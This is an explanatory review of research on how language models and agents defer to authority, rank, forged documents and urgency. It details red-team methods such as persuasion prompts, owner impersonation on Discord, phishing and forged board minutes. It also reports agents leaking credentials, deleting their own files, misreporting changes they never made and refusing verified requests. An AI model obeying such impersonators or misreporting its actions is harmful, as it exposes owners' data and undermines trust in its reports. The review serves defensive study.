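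Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, compared orders with and without a superior's authority on a much larger scale, collecting about 10 million decisions from 20 models. Some cases were invented, and others came from real discharge notes. In one case from a discharge note, the previous day's chart recommended blood tests and a follow-up visit, and someone asked the model not to arrange them. The model then chose among four actions, two of them unsafe.

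Without a safety reminder, the models chose an unsafe action in 14.3% of cases when the request came with no added pressure, and in 16.0% when it was an order from a superior. In the discharge cases, these rates were 44.4%, the lowest of any condition, and 48.6%, tied for the highest. The models' main failure was therefore following requests that contradicted the chart, whoever made them.

When the model was assured that someone else would be accountable, much as Dr Smith had promised to sign the authorisation, the overall rate of unsafe choices was 15.3%. The rate under time pressure was also between the rates for the neutral request and the superior's order. The unsafe actions were always options A and B, so a general preference for early letters could have inflated all the rates, but it would not explain the differences between conditions.

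### Rank between agents

An agent may also take orders from another agent. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, set up conversations between two copies of a model in unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a chief financial officer and an accountant. They used six models and 14 pairs of roles. In one experiment, one agent tried to persuade the other, and in another, it made a request that models should refuse, such as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes.

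Agents in the senior role did better at both, by a few percentage points:

| Model | Persuasion, junior speaker | Persuasion, senior speaker | Unsafe compliance, junior requester | Unsafe compliance, senior requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
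| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the effect to models copying the dynamics of the human conversations they learn from. This could lead the junior agent to defer to rank, or the agent playing the principal to argue more forcefully than the one playing the teacher. Because each model wrote both sides of the conversation, the experiment can't separate deference from better persuasion. Giving the speaker a fixed script and changing only the title would separate them.

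Vijjini and colleagues also told the models to avoid these effects. GPT-5's persuasion rates fell to 1.6% for junior speakers and 1.8% for senior ones, and its unsafe compliance almost disappeared. But an agent that almost nobody can persuade will also reject good arguments, so the instruction may have made GPT-5 resist persuasion in general rather than disregard rank. The smaller open models changed much less. The speakers' ranks were genuine within the story, so the agents had no false title to detect.

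### Famous names and forbidden requests

If a model should refuse a request from anyone, the requester's title is not a good reason to grant it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. They tested Cialdini's six original principles of persuasion and a seventh he added later, unity, an appeal to shared identity. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone, and ran 126,000 conversations in all.

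Persuasion raised compliance, including partial compliance, from 35.3% to 51.3%. Authority raised it from 25% to 35%. In the published example, both versions of the authority prompt mention a famous scientist and a stranger, and only the person who asks the question changes, so the presence of a famous name alone can't explain the increase. But a famous chemist also has a more believable reason to ask about chemistry, so the models may have responded to a seemingly legitimate purpose as well as to fame.

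The scarcity prompt raised compliance from 54% to 63%. It also tested urgency, because the published example implied that a system was about to shut down. Commitment, in which the user first got help with an easier request, produced the largest increase, from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles on these figures, because the effects depended heavily on wording. Each principle had 18,000 conversations but only one pair of prompt designs. The phishing experiment had the same weakness, with only one email per cue.

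Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026) that newer models' compliance drops sharply when they detect a persuasion tactic, so the team had to word its time pressure less conspicuously. The students who distrusted crude appeals in phishing emails reacted similarly.

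## False claims in official notes, records and tool results

A false claim can gain authority from the document it appears in, even if no particular person vouches for it. Discharge notes, database entries and software tool output all look official. An agent may also have less reason to question them than it would a stranger's email, because reading such documents is often its job.

### Invented advice in hospital notes

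In February 2026, Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* on how readily language models accept false medical claims from hospital notes and from social media. They sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the New York hospital group that led the study, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)

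For the hospital notes, two physicians took real discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each. For social media, physicians picked 140 pieces of misinformation from more than 760 posts on public forums. Physicians also wrote 300 short clinical scenarios for the study. The researchers asked each model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, and recorded whether it accepted the false claim.

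The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts.

The researchers then repeated each case with ten rhetorical framings, one of which backed the claim with a senior doctor's authority. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes a version in which the user claims to be that doctor, while Dennstädt quotes one that mentions the doctor in the third person. *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media* reports that acceptance rose to 34.6% with this framing, less than three percentage points above the rate without it. The models became more likely to accept claims in the notes and the physicians' scenarios, but there was no material difference for claims in the social media posts.

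Saying that many people supported a claim had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, cutting acceptance to about one in eight. The models had instructions to look for errors, so they may have treated a weak argument as a sign of one.

On these figures, format mattered far more than named authority, with a gap of about 37 points between notes and posts. But the evidence for the small effect of authority is better, because adding the endorsement left the claim unchanged, whereas the notes and posts contained different claims. The posts included folk remedies such as rectal garlic, which a model might reject more readily in any format than one altered note's recommendation of cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

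The models also rejected most of the false claims in the physicians' scenarios, so clinical subject matter and a professional author were not enough to make them accept a claim. The discharge notes may have been more convincing because each one surrounded a single false line with many true details. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to put the cold-milk advice in a forum post and the garlic claim in a discharge note. Format probably matters more than a doctor's endorsement, but this study can't show by how much. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, went further and told journalists that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness.

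Fabricated academic evidence raises a similar problem. In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got several commercial models to repeat misleading claims supported by invented statistics and case studies. But they also instructed the models to use those claims, so the result doesn't show how much the false evidence contributed.

The averages in the medical study also hide large differences between models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the most robust, accepting 10.6%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none because it refused to answer almost everything. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* quotes the researchers' conclusion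 that safety seems to depend less on scale than on grounding in facts and on safeguards that take account of context. The larger models in this study were generally safer, though the researchers may be right about what developers should do next.

The models could at least judge these medical claims from memory, which would be no help against a forged bank account number.

### A user's document against a database

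Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to give a model facts it may not have learned in training. Software searches a database for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If the user has also supplied a passage, the retrieved passages may contradict it.

In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) created such disagreements from a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they made a second version of the passage with a false answer, for example by substituting another person or date. They also had a model reword one version, so that the two differed in wording but had nearly the same content. They then gave the model being tested both passages, one as a database result and the other as part of the user's message, and asked the question.

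By swapping the passages, Li and colleagues could compare the model's errors when the user was wrong with its errors when the database was wrong. They called the difference authority bias:

bias = | error rate when the user is wrong − error rate when the database is wrong |

A model that gave both sources equal weight would score zero. All six models in the main experiment made more errors when the user was wrong:

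| Model | Errors, database wrong | Errors, user wrong | Difference (points) | Difference with the user's passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.4% | 11.6% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 10.5% | 24.6% | 14.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.9% | 24.1% | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.2% | 16.1% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral | 2.5% | 19.8% | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Vicuna | 9.7% | 32.8% | 23.1 | 1.5 |

For the last column, the researchers reversed the usual order and put the user's passage before the database's. The bias toward the user's passage shrank in every model and almost disappeared in Vicuna, so some of what looks like trust in the user was probably a preference for whichever passage came last. The researchers nevertheless concluded that order was not a significant factor, because the bias remained.

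The user in this experiment had no title and claimed no expertise. Li and colleagues distinguish the effect from sycophancy because the user expressed no preference for an answer, but it is still deference to the user rather than to rank. The prompt also did not say that the database was more reliable. An agent that pays suppliers has more reason to trust its own records and might defer to them more.

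Even without that reason, the models still answered correctly between 67% and 88% of the time when the user's passage was false. They may have memorized some of the answers, since Wikipedia is a standard source of training text.

Li and colleagues also asked five of the models directly which passage was more credible. The models were told which passage came from the user and which from the database, but they chose correctly between 49% and 59% of the time, little better than guessing. They answered between 88% and 94% of the questions correctly when given only the correct passage, so they could read the facts well enough but had trouble judging which source to believe.

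The researchers first tried two standard remedies. Further training on about 900 examples worked poorly on the most plausible false answers. Asking the models to assess both sources before answering made them less likely to follow a mistaken user, but more likely to follow an incorrect database record. The instruction seems to have made the models rely more on the database and less on the user, without improving their judgement.

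The remedy they proposed instead, called Conflict Detection Enhanced Query (CDEQ), checks the disputed facts outside the model. It works in three steps:

1. A language model finds pairs of sentences in the two passages that contradict each other.
2. Software breaks these sentences into single facts, looks each one up with Google and scores how well the results support it.
3. The answering model receives both passages again, with their scores and a statement of which source is more reliable.

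On Llama 3 8B, a newer model tested separately, CDEQ cut the bias from 15.4 points to 5.3 on the most misleading questions. CDEQ took about 4.3 seconds per question, while asking the model to reason about the sources took 0.4 seconds.

Checking a claim with a Google search works for public facts, such as who founded a company, but not for private ones, such as which bank account a supplier gave its customer.

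This is the closest test of whether a model abandons a fact it can read in a source, but it used old models. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2022 and 2023, and Llama 3 from 2024. In Tripathi and colleagues' more recent test with hospital records, the strongest models rarely or never deferred to a user who contradicted the record. The table's error rates are therefore a poor estimate for current agents, although the method of swapping the sources would still work on them.

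### A note that returns as a tool result

Agents also write records that they or other agents read later. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer has an enterprise subscription and saves the guess in its memory. When an agent looks up the customer in a later session, a tool returns the guess with a record number and a timestamp. The guess now looks like verified information, although nobody has checked it.

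Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, uses this scenario to introduce three experiments on Claude Opus 5. In each conversation, the model had to give the colour code assigned to an item with a meaningless name. It could answer amber, orchid or sable, or abstain if it had too little information. Bronder planted a code in one of the messages and, in the trials that mattered most, made it the wrong one. The three experiments produced these numbers of false answers:

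| Where the false code appeared | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| In an earlier remark by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| In plain text announced in advance | – | – | 60 of 60 |

The first two studies seem to show that a tool result carries more authority than the model's own earlier words. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047 in the second study, which Bronder preregistered), but its size varied, as the rate for tool results halved between two runs four days apart. The effect also seemed to depend on which code was used. In the first study, the model adopted "sable" from the tool result in all eight false trials but "amber" in only two of eight.

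Bronder's comparison was uneven, though, because the user told the model at the start of each conversation to retrieve a particular record. The tool result supplied that record, while the assistant's remark was an unsupported statement that nobody had asked for. The model abstained in every scorable trial where only the remark contained the code, including those where the code was correct. It did the same when no message contained a code, so the comparison was in effect between a tool result and no code at all.

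Bronder made the third study fairer to plain text. The user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. Both arrived in the last message, one as a tool result and the other as ordinary text in the same layout. Only one record concerned the item in question, and Bronder varied which. The model adopted the false code from the text every time, and from the tool result in all but three trials, in which it abstained.

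This result showed that a false code could be convincing without arriving as a tool result, so the earlier gap was no longer evidence that the model ranks tools above text. More likely, the model used whatever record the task told it to consult. In Bronder's summary, the model responds to all the messages together, including the instructions, position and layout.

The third study also does not show that tool results and text carry equal weight. The text condition had already reached 100%, so a tool result could not have produced a higher rate. The two records also never had different codes for the same item, so the study did not directly test which one the model relies on more.

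In these trials, nothing in the conversation contradicted the planted code, so Claude never had to abandon a fact it had a source for. Hofling's nurses, by contrast, could read the correct limit on the label. Adopting the code may have been a sensible way to complete an artificial task. The experiments are more relevant to cases where a fraudster's account number has already replaced the real one in a supplier record and the next agent has no other source to check.

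### Why the "unchecked" label did not help

In the first study, adding warnings to the tool result did not reduce the model's use of a false code. One version had ten extra fields, including a support status of "unchecked" and a notice that retrieving a record does not verify it. The model adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials with these fields and 14 of 24 without them. When the planted code was correct, the model used it in only 3 of 12 trials with the extra fields, compared with 11 of 12 without them.

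Bronder does not identify a cause, and because ten fields were added at once, the effect of the word "unchecked" is unknown. But the design suggests a likely explanation. Every record in this condition had the same label, whether its code was right or wrong, and the model had no way to check. The label could therefore make the model more reluctant to use any record, but it could not help the model identify the false ones.

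Combining the trials supports this reading. The model used the code in 25 of 36 trials without the extra fields and in 18 of 36 with them, a drop small enough to be chance. All of the drop came from trials with correct codes, but that was probably chance, since the model saw nothing that distinguished a correct code from a false one.

The ordinary version of the record already contained warnings. One field listed the basis for the code as "inferred", and according to the tool's description, its contents were not verification. More warnings of the same kind may have added little.

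Provenance labels should work better when they vary from record to record, as in the payment example, where account numbers are marked "confirmed by phone" or "copied from an email". They should also help more if the agent can act on them. In a separate run where Claude had a reliable checking tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code.

### Labels in front of the same claim

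A single word in front of a claim can change how a model uses it. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) gave models 500 exam questions with ten options each. Before each question, they inserted a statement that a particular wrong option was the answer, and changed only the label in front of that statement.

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the statement. With the statement but no label, it chose the false option 72.4% of the time. The label "Instruction" raised this to 95.6% and "Reference" to 80.2%, while "Evidence" left it almost unchanged at 71.6%. "Example" reduced it to 11.4%.

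Most of the 84-point range therefore comes from the model ignoring the statement when it is labeled "Example", not from official-sounding labels making it more convincing. Ignoring it is sensible, because an example need not be about the question at hand. A model can also follow an "Instruction" to choose an option without believing that the option is correct. "Reference" is the label closest to an institutional cue, and it added only about eight points.

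The other three models also adopted the false option least often after "Example", but the most effective label differed among them. Llama 3 8B adopted the false option most often after "Zorple", a word the researchers had made up, at a rate of 88.4%. At least in that model, a label could be effective without suggesting authority or anything else.

The effect also depended on the task. When Zhu and colleagues put the false answer into a short background passage, as a retrieval system might, GPT-5.5 adopted it 39.4% of the time after the label "Reference", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% after "Example". On arithmetic problems it never adopted a false earlier solution, presumably because it worked out the answer itself. But when the model had to write a short answer instead of choosing a letter, "Reference" had a much larger effect, raising adoption from 15.2% to 76.0%. Agents usually read passages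 and write in words, so neither the largest nor the smallest effect necessarily applies to them.

### An unnamed expert against a stated track record

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, attributed the same wrong option to different sources. They used 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages, and added one sentence to each saying that an expert, a majority, a student or another AI had chosen the option. Other versions attributed it to someone who is right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

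Their main measure ignores questions that the model would have got wrong anyway:

switching rate = correct answers that changed to the named wrong option / all answers that were correct without the cue

(They left out replies that contained no valid answer.) Across the four models, the switching rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. By model, the rates were:

| Model | Expert | Majority | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
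|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Bayes' rule shows how much the stated track record should matter. Suppose a question has ten options and the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. If the source is right 20% of the time, its answer is evidence for that option over any other by a ratio of 0.20 / 0.089, or about 2.25. If it is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.011, or about 81. A model that believes the stated figures should therefore switch to the better source's answer far more often.

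Gemma and Claude did so, but Qwen followed all three sources about equally often, so it seems to have responded to the mention of a source and ignored the number. GPT-5.4 also varied little between sources, but it rarely followed any of them. It may have discounted unverified figures.

All four models followed the unnamed expert more often than the source that was right 90% of the time. The gap was clearly larger than the sampling error only for Claude, and each cue had just one wording. Still, the result suggests that the word "expert" can influence a model more than a stated record of accuracy.

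Some of this deference may be reasonable, because it was more common on questions where a model was likely to be unsure. The average switching rate was 6.6% on English questions that all three of the other models answered correctly, and 27.8% on those that none of them did. A correct answer to a hard question may also have been a lucky guess. Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could and allowed only a single letter as a reply, so the models could not ask who the expert was. The models also had no document in which to look up the answer.

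## Impersonated managers and owners in working agents

The models in those exam tests could only choose a letter. A working agent can check a sender's address, search its files or ask its owner a question before it acts, but it can also hand over passwords or delete records. Security researchers, academics and journalists have tried to deceive such agents by posing as managers, owners and boards of directors. Most of their reports describe individual cases, which can show that an attack works but not how often it works.

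### A team lead who needed passwords

The data security company Varonis built an email agent on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes four phishing attempts against it.

The agent monitored a Gmail inbox that Varonis had filled with invented business material, including cloud credentials, customer records and conversations with colleagues. One part of the agent read each email and planned a response, and another carried out the plan using a browser, a command line and Google's office tools. Varonis tested two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with two sets of standing instructions. The Generic set covered only productivity, while the Strict set added instructions to be cautious of phishing and to verify senders' identities before acting on requests.

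| What the attacker sent | Result with Generic instructions | Result with Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A request from "Dan", the team lead, for credentials during a supposed production problem | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials |
| A colleague's request for the week's customer list, for a presentation | Sent the list | Sent the list |
| A $100 gift card offer with a link to a fake website | Opened the site and entered made-up credentials, then recognised the fraud | Blocked it immediately |
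| A request to connect a malicious timesheet app to a Google account | Inspected the app's website and stopped | Inspected the app's website and stopped |

Dan's email came from an outside Gmail account. The agent searched the mailbox, found cloud keys, database passwords and server logins, and sent them to that account in plain text. The customer list contained 247 companies, with contract dates and about $1.28 million in monthly revenue.

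Varonis blames the first failure on urgency, arguing that the agent put the emergency ahead of checking who had sent the email. Its evidence is an explanation the agent gave afterward, as Hofling's nurses did in their interviews, in which the agent acknowledged breaking the policy. However, Varonis calls the same email "casual" in its introduction.

The agent sent the customer list under both sets of instructions, although the request involved no emergency, and this is better evidence against urgency as the main cause. Both successful requests looked like ordinary work for a colleague, and the agent could fulfil them just by replying. The two less successful attacks relied on suspicious websites, which the agent could inspect. An instruction to verify identity may therefore work less well when the sender's address is the only technically odd thing about a message.

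Varonis doesn't say how many trials it ran, so readers can't calculate a failure rate for either model. It says the email safety section "measurably reduced compromise rates" but doesn't publish the rates. Varonis sells protection against data leaks and ends its report by offering a demonstration, so it has an interest in alarming results, although it does report the attacks that failed.

A larger test found a similar contrast between familiar phishing and plausible requests from colleagues. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six agents phishing emails from older public collections, and the agents caught all of them. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and used each agent's responses to improve the model's instructions. Four of the six agents were much more vulnerable to the new emails, while results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained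 fairly stable.

One email that fooled Kimi K2.5 came from someone posing as a software architect, who continued a friendly discussion of a data migration and asked for an access token. The only deadline was a switchover the following Monday. The agents in this benchmark chose actions and drafted replies without carrying them out, so it measures willingness to comply, not completed harmful actions.

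### Posing as an agent's owner

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and access to files, a command line and the chat service Discord. Each had an owner who had set it up and held authority over it. The team let other people message the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice, so the agents were more exposed than they should be in normal use.

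One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information until Ash treated the requests as suspicious and refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID was wrong and refused.

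The researcher then opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". This time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access. The researcher needed only a display name and a suitable tone to achieve this, and it was a harmful execution by any definition.

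The permanent ID mattered in the first attempt, but the report doesn't establish that Ash could see only a display name in the second. According to the report, Ash relied mainly on the name and tone and made no further checks. Ash had also lost access to the earlier conversation, including its suspicions and the messages that linked this ID to someone other than Chris. Even if the ID was visible in the new channel, Ash could not have used it to recognise its owner without knowing Chris's ID. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every conversation.

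That only helps if the stored ID is the right one. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes a flaw in how OpenClaw built its lists of trusted users on some chat services. OpenClaw looked people up by name, so an attacker who copied a trusted user's display name before the service restarted could get their own permanent ID onto the list. The attacker would then have passed later ID checks.

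Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found the private-channel method. In one failed attempt, a researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, from a personal address. The researcher claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, rejected the claim. Mira pointed out that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked the agents to distrust established contacts.

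The two agents were right to refuse, but they did a poor job of verification. They asked for confirmation on Discord, where someone using Andy's account replied that he was still Andy. A thief using the account would have said the same. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account.

The researcher offered other proof of identity, including a photograph. Doug refused on the grounds that the sender controlled the evidence. That is a good reason to distrust a stranger, but the same reasoning would have left a real owner whose account had been stolen with no way to regain control.

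In another failed attempt, a researcher used official-looking configuration commands and tags to claim special privileges. The agent rejected more than 14 variations and said the tags gave the sender no authority. The forged format was an institutional cue, but the agent recognised that anyone in the conversation could type it.

These cases don't provide success rates, and the researchers did not record every failed attempt. The cases also can't show whether Claude resists impersonation better than Kimi, because the impersonations of Andy and Chris used different stories and channels. The two attempts on Ash are more informative, since the agent, the attacker and the false name stayed the same. But moving to a new channel removed the conversation history as well as changing the setting, so the two attempts still differed in more than one way.

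Agents seem to do much better when they have an explicit rule and a reliable way to apply it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested requests for changes that an agent was supposed to make only after valid verification. Two GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral 14B never made an unverified change in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Each model's true failure rate on these tests is therefore probably below 0.4%.

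Smaller models did worse, in different ways. Ministral 3B made or claimed to make an unverified change in 36% of conversations where the user claimed authority, compared with at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B broke the rule in only 1.3% of conversations, but refused half of the verified requests. In another fifth of the verified cases, it told the user it had made the change but had not called the tool.

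Boots, by contrast, found no evidence that an authority cue increased violations in agent-to-agent tests, although agents still exceeded their permissions. Impersonating a manager may add little when an agent already obeys strangers.

### Forged rules and board minutes

Some impostors gave an agent documents instead of posing as its owner. In Project Vend, the startup Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. In November 2025 the companies installed the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and invited the journalists to test it.

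Joanna Stern's article about the trial, republished by To Vima, describes two successful uses of invented company authority. In the first week, when Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newspaper's director of data journalism told the agent it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero.

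A second version, which followed after about a week, used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then the investigations reporter Katherine Long produced a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. She also forged minutes of a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

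Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything became free again. Seymour had not provided an independent check. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. In Anthropic's own offices, Seymour had approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them.

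Anthropic had introduced the new model and the chief executive after similar problems in its own offices, before the forged board papers appeared. Andon Labs ended the newsroom trial soon after the boardroom coup, and neither Stern nor Anthropic reports a change aimed specifically at forged documents.

Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before making an offer. This improved ordinary business decisions, but researching prices does not help an agent verify who sits on its board. Anthropic also says it had added no new defences against manipulation.

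The two companies suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled with instructions and conversations. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers to customers. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by giving the same documents to an agent with a fresh context window or the normal safeguards. Unlike a long conversation alone, the forged minutes also gave the agents an apparent reason to change their goals.

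Anthropic's staff had done something similar without forged papers. While the shop was choosing a name for its chief executive agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion, and Claudius accepted the claim. After someone suggested naming the agent after an employee called Mihir, Claudius confused the naming vote with an election and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. The project's overseers had to intervene. The employees were joking, but their false claim about a vote had helped lead Claudius to recognise Mihir's authority as chief executive.

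### Whether urgency does the work

Several successful deceptions of the *Agents of Chaos* agents involved urgency. In one, a researcher told Ash that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. After the main study, another researcher used the false "Chris" identity again to report an emergency, and Ash emailed a defamatory warning to its contacts. But the agents in that study also did most of what strangers asked even when the strangers claimed no emergency, so we can't tell from these cases whether urgency made the difference.

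There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the deadline in an impostor's message and counts the agent's harmful actions. *PropensityBench* (2025) varies the deadline from distant to already missed, but the pressure comes from the agent's task rather than from an impostor's claim. Other studies come closer to this design.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing agents in a simulated company. An environmental rule favoured certified suppliers, and employees tried to persuade the agents to ignore it. The researchers tested deadline urgency separately from eight other tactics. In one setting, the rule was worded as a neutral fact and carried a small fine. When the employee cited a deadline in that setting, no model chose a certified supplier in more than 9% of cases. Claims of authority often made the agents refuse.

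The suppliers also differed in speed, so this is weaker evidence for urgency than it looks. The certified ones took seven or eight days to deliver and the others two or three, so a deadline was a practical reason to choose an uncertified supplier. The uncertified ones were also much cheaper, and the agents had instructions to consider both cost and delivery. In the supplier-payment example, a deadline has no bearing on which bank account is correct, so an agent has less reason to let it affect the decision.

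*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested urgency as part of a more elaborate fraud against two coding agents. The full attack combined an invented policy, an apparent shortcut, a story about deprivation, urgency and official branding. The researchers removed one part at a time and measured the share of 56 test environments in which the fraud succeeded:

| Version of the attack | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
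|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.9% | 85.7% |
| Without urgency | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Without official branding | 43.0% | 29.0% |
| Without the invented policy | 41.0% | 12.5% |
| Without the deprivation story | 43.0% | 18.0% |
| Without the shortcut | 54.0% | 27.0% |

Urgency contributed to this attack, especially against Codex. But removing any of the other parts from the Codex attack also cut its success rate by more than half. The five reductions add up to about 321 percentage points, although the complete attack succeeded only 85.7% of the time, so the parts must depend on one another, and it makes little sense to assign each a share of the success. The experiment also doesn't show what urgency would do on its own.

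Urgency can also expose an attacker. When Tan and colleagues replaced appeals to an existing commitment with authority and urgency, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 caught every phishing email and complied with none. Urgency alone may not explain this result, since the other techniques changed too, but the result fits Mira's response to the false Andy. Human readers were similarly divided in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), where those who mentioned urgency in phishing emails found it convincing about as often as suspicious.

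A deadline can influence agents even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed more deals when they received a short reminder of urgency at every turn than when they received an exact countdown. The reminder contained less information than the countdown, so its effect came from the wording or the repetition. However, the agents faced a real deadline, so their response was sensible.

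Omar and colleagues' clinical experiment tested time pressure on its own, though the models chose from a list of actions instead of using tools. Urgency added less than two percentage points to the average rate of unsafe choices, far less than its apparent effect in the purchasing and coding experiments.

### Pressure to answer without checking

A deadline may also work indirectly, by implying that the agent must act without asking questions. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested threats separately from instructions that forbid a cautious response. It gave 11 models three kinds of task: recognising unanswerable questions, asking for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and finding errors in proposed solutions. Some prompts threatened the model with shutdown or replacement. Others told it to answer every question, not to ask for clarification or not to report errors. Another set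 combined threats with these instructions.

Threats alone had almost no effect. Adding an instruction not to refuse made eight of the 11 models much less accurate. The same eight also did worse with the instruction alone, which lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.1% to 62.3%. Part of this result follows from the scoring, because a model that obeys the instruction must get unanswerable questions wrong. Still, the experiment shows which of two conflicting demands each model follows.

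Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed overall, but under the combined pressure both became significantly less likely to ask for clarification. Sonnet's score on the clarification tasks fell by about 20 percentage points. This matters more for pretexting than the average does, because an agent often needs to ask a question before it can safely act on a plausible request.

A follow-up to Kumar's experiment, with 5,470 evaluations of eight models, increased the pressure in five steps. Most of the questions concerned invented places, such as a country that doesn't exist. The measure was resistance to fabrication, meaning the share of responses in which the model did not make up an answer:

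| Instruction in the system prompt | Resistance to fabrication |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 87.6% |
| Encouragement to try even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| Demand for a direct answer, with a ban on admitting ignorance | 64.7% |
| Stronger demand never to refuse | 53.7% |
| Threat of shutdown or replacement | 51.5% |

The largest drop, 26 points, came when the instructions forbade the model to admit ignorance. That step also changed encouragement into a firm demand, so the ban may not explain the whole drop. The final threat led to a further drop of only 2.2 points on these geography questions, although resistance was already low by then.

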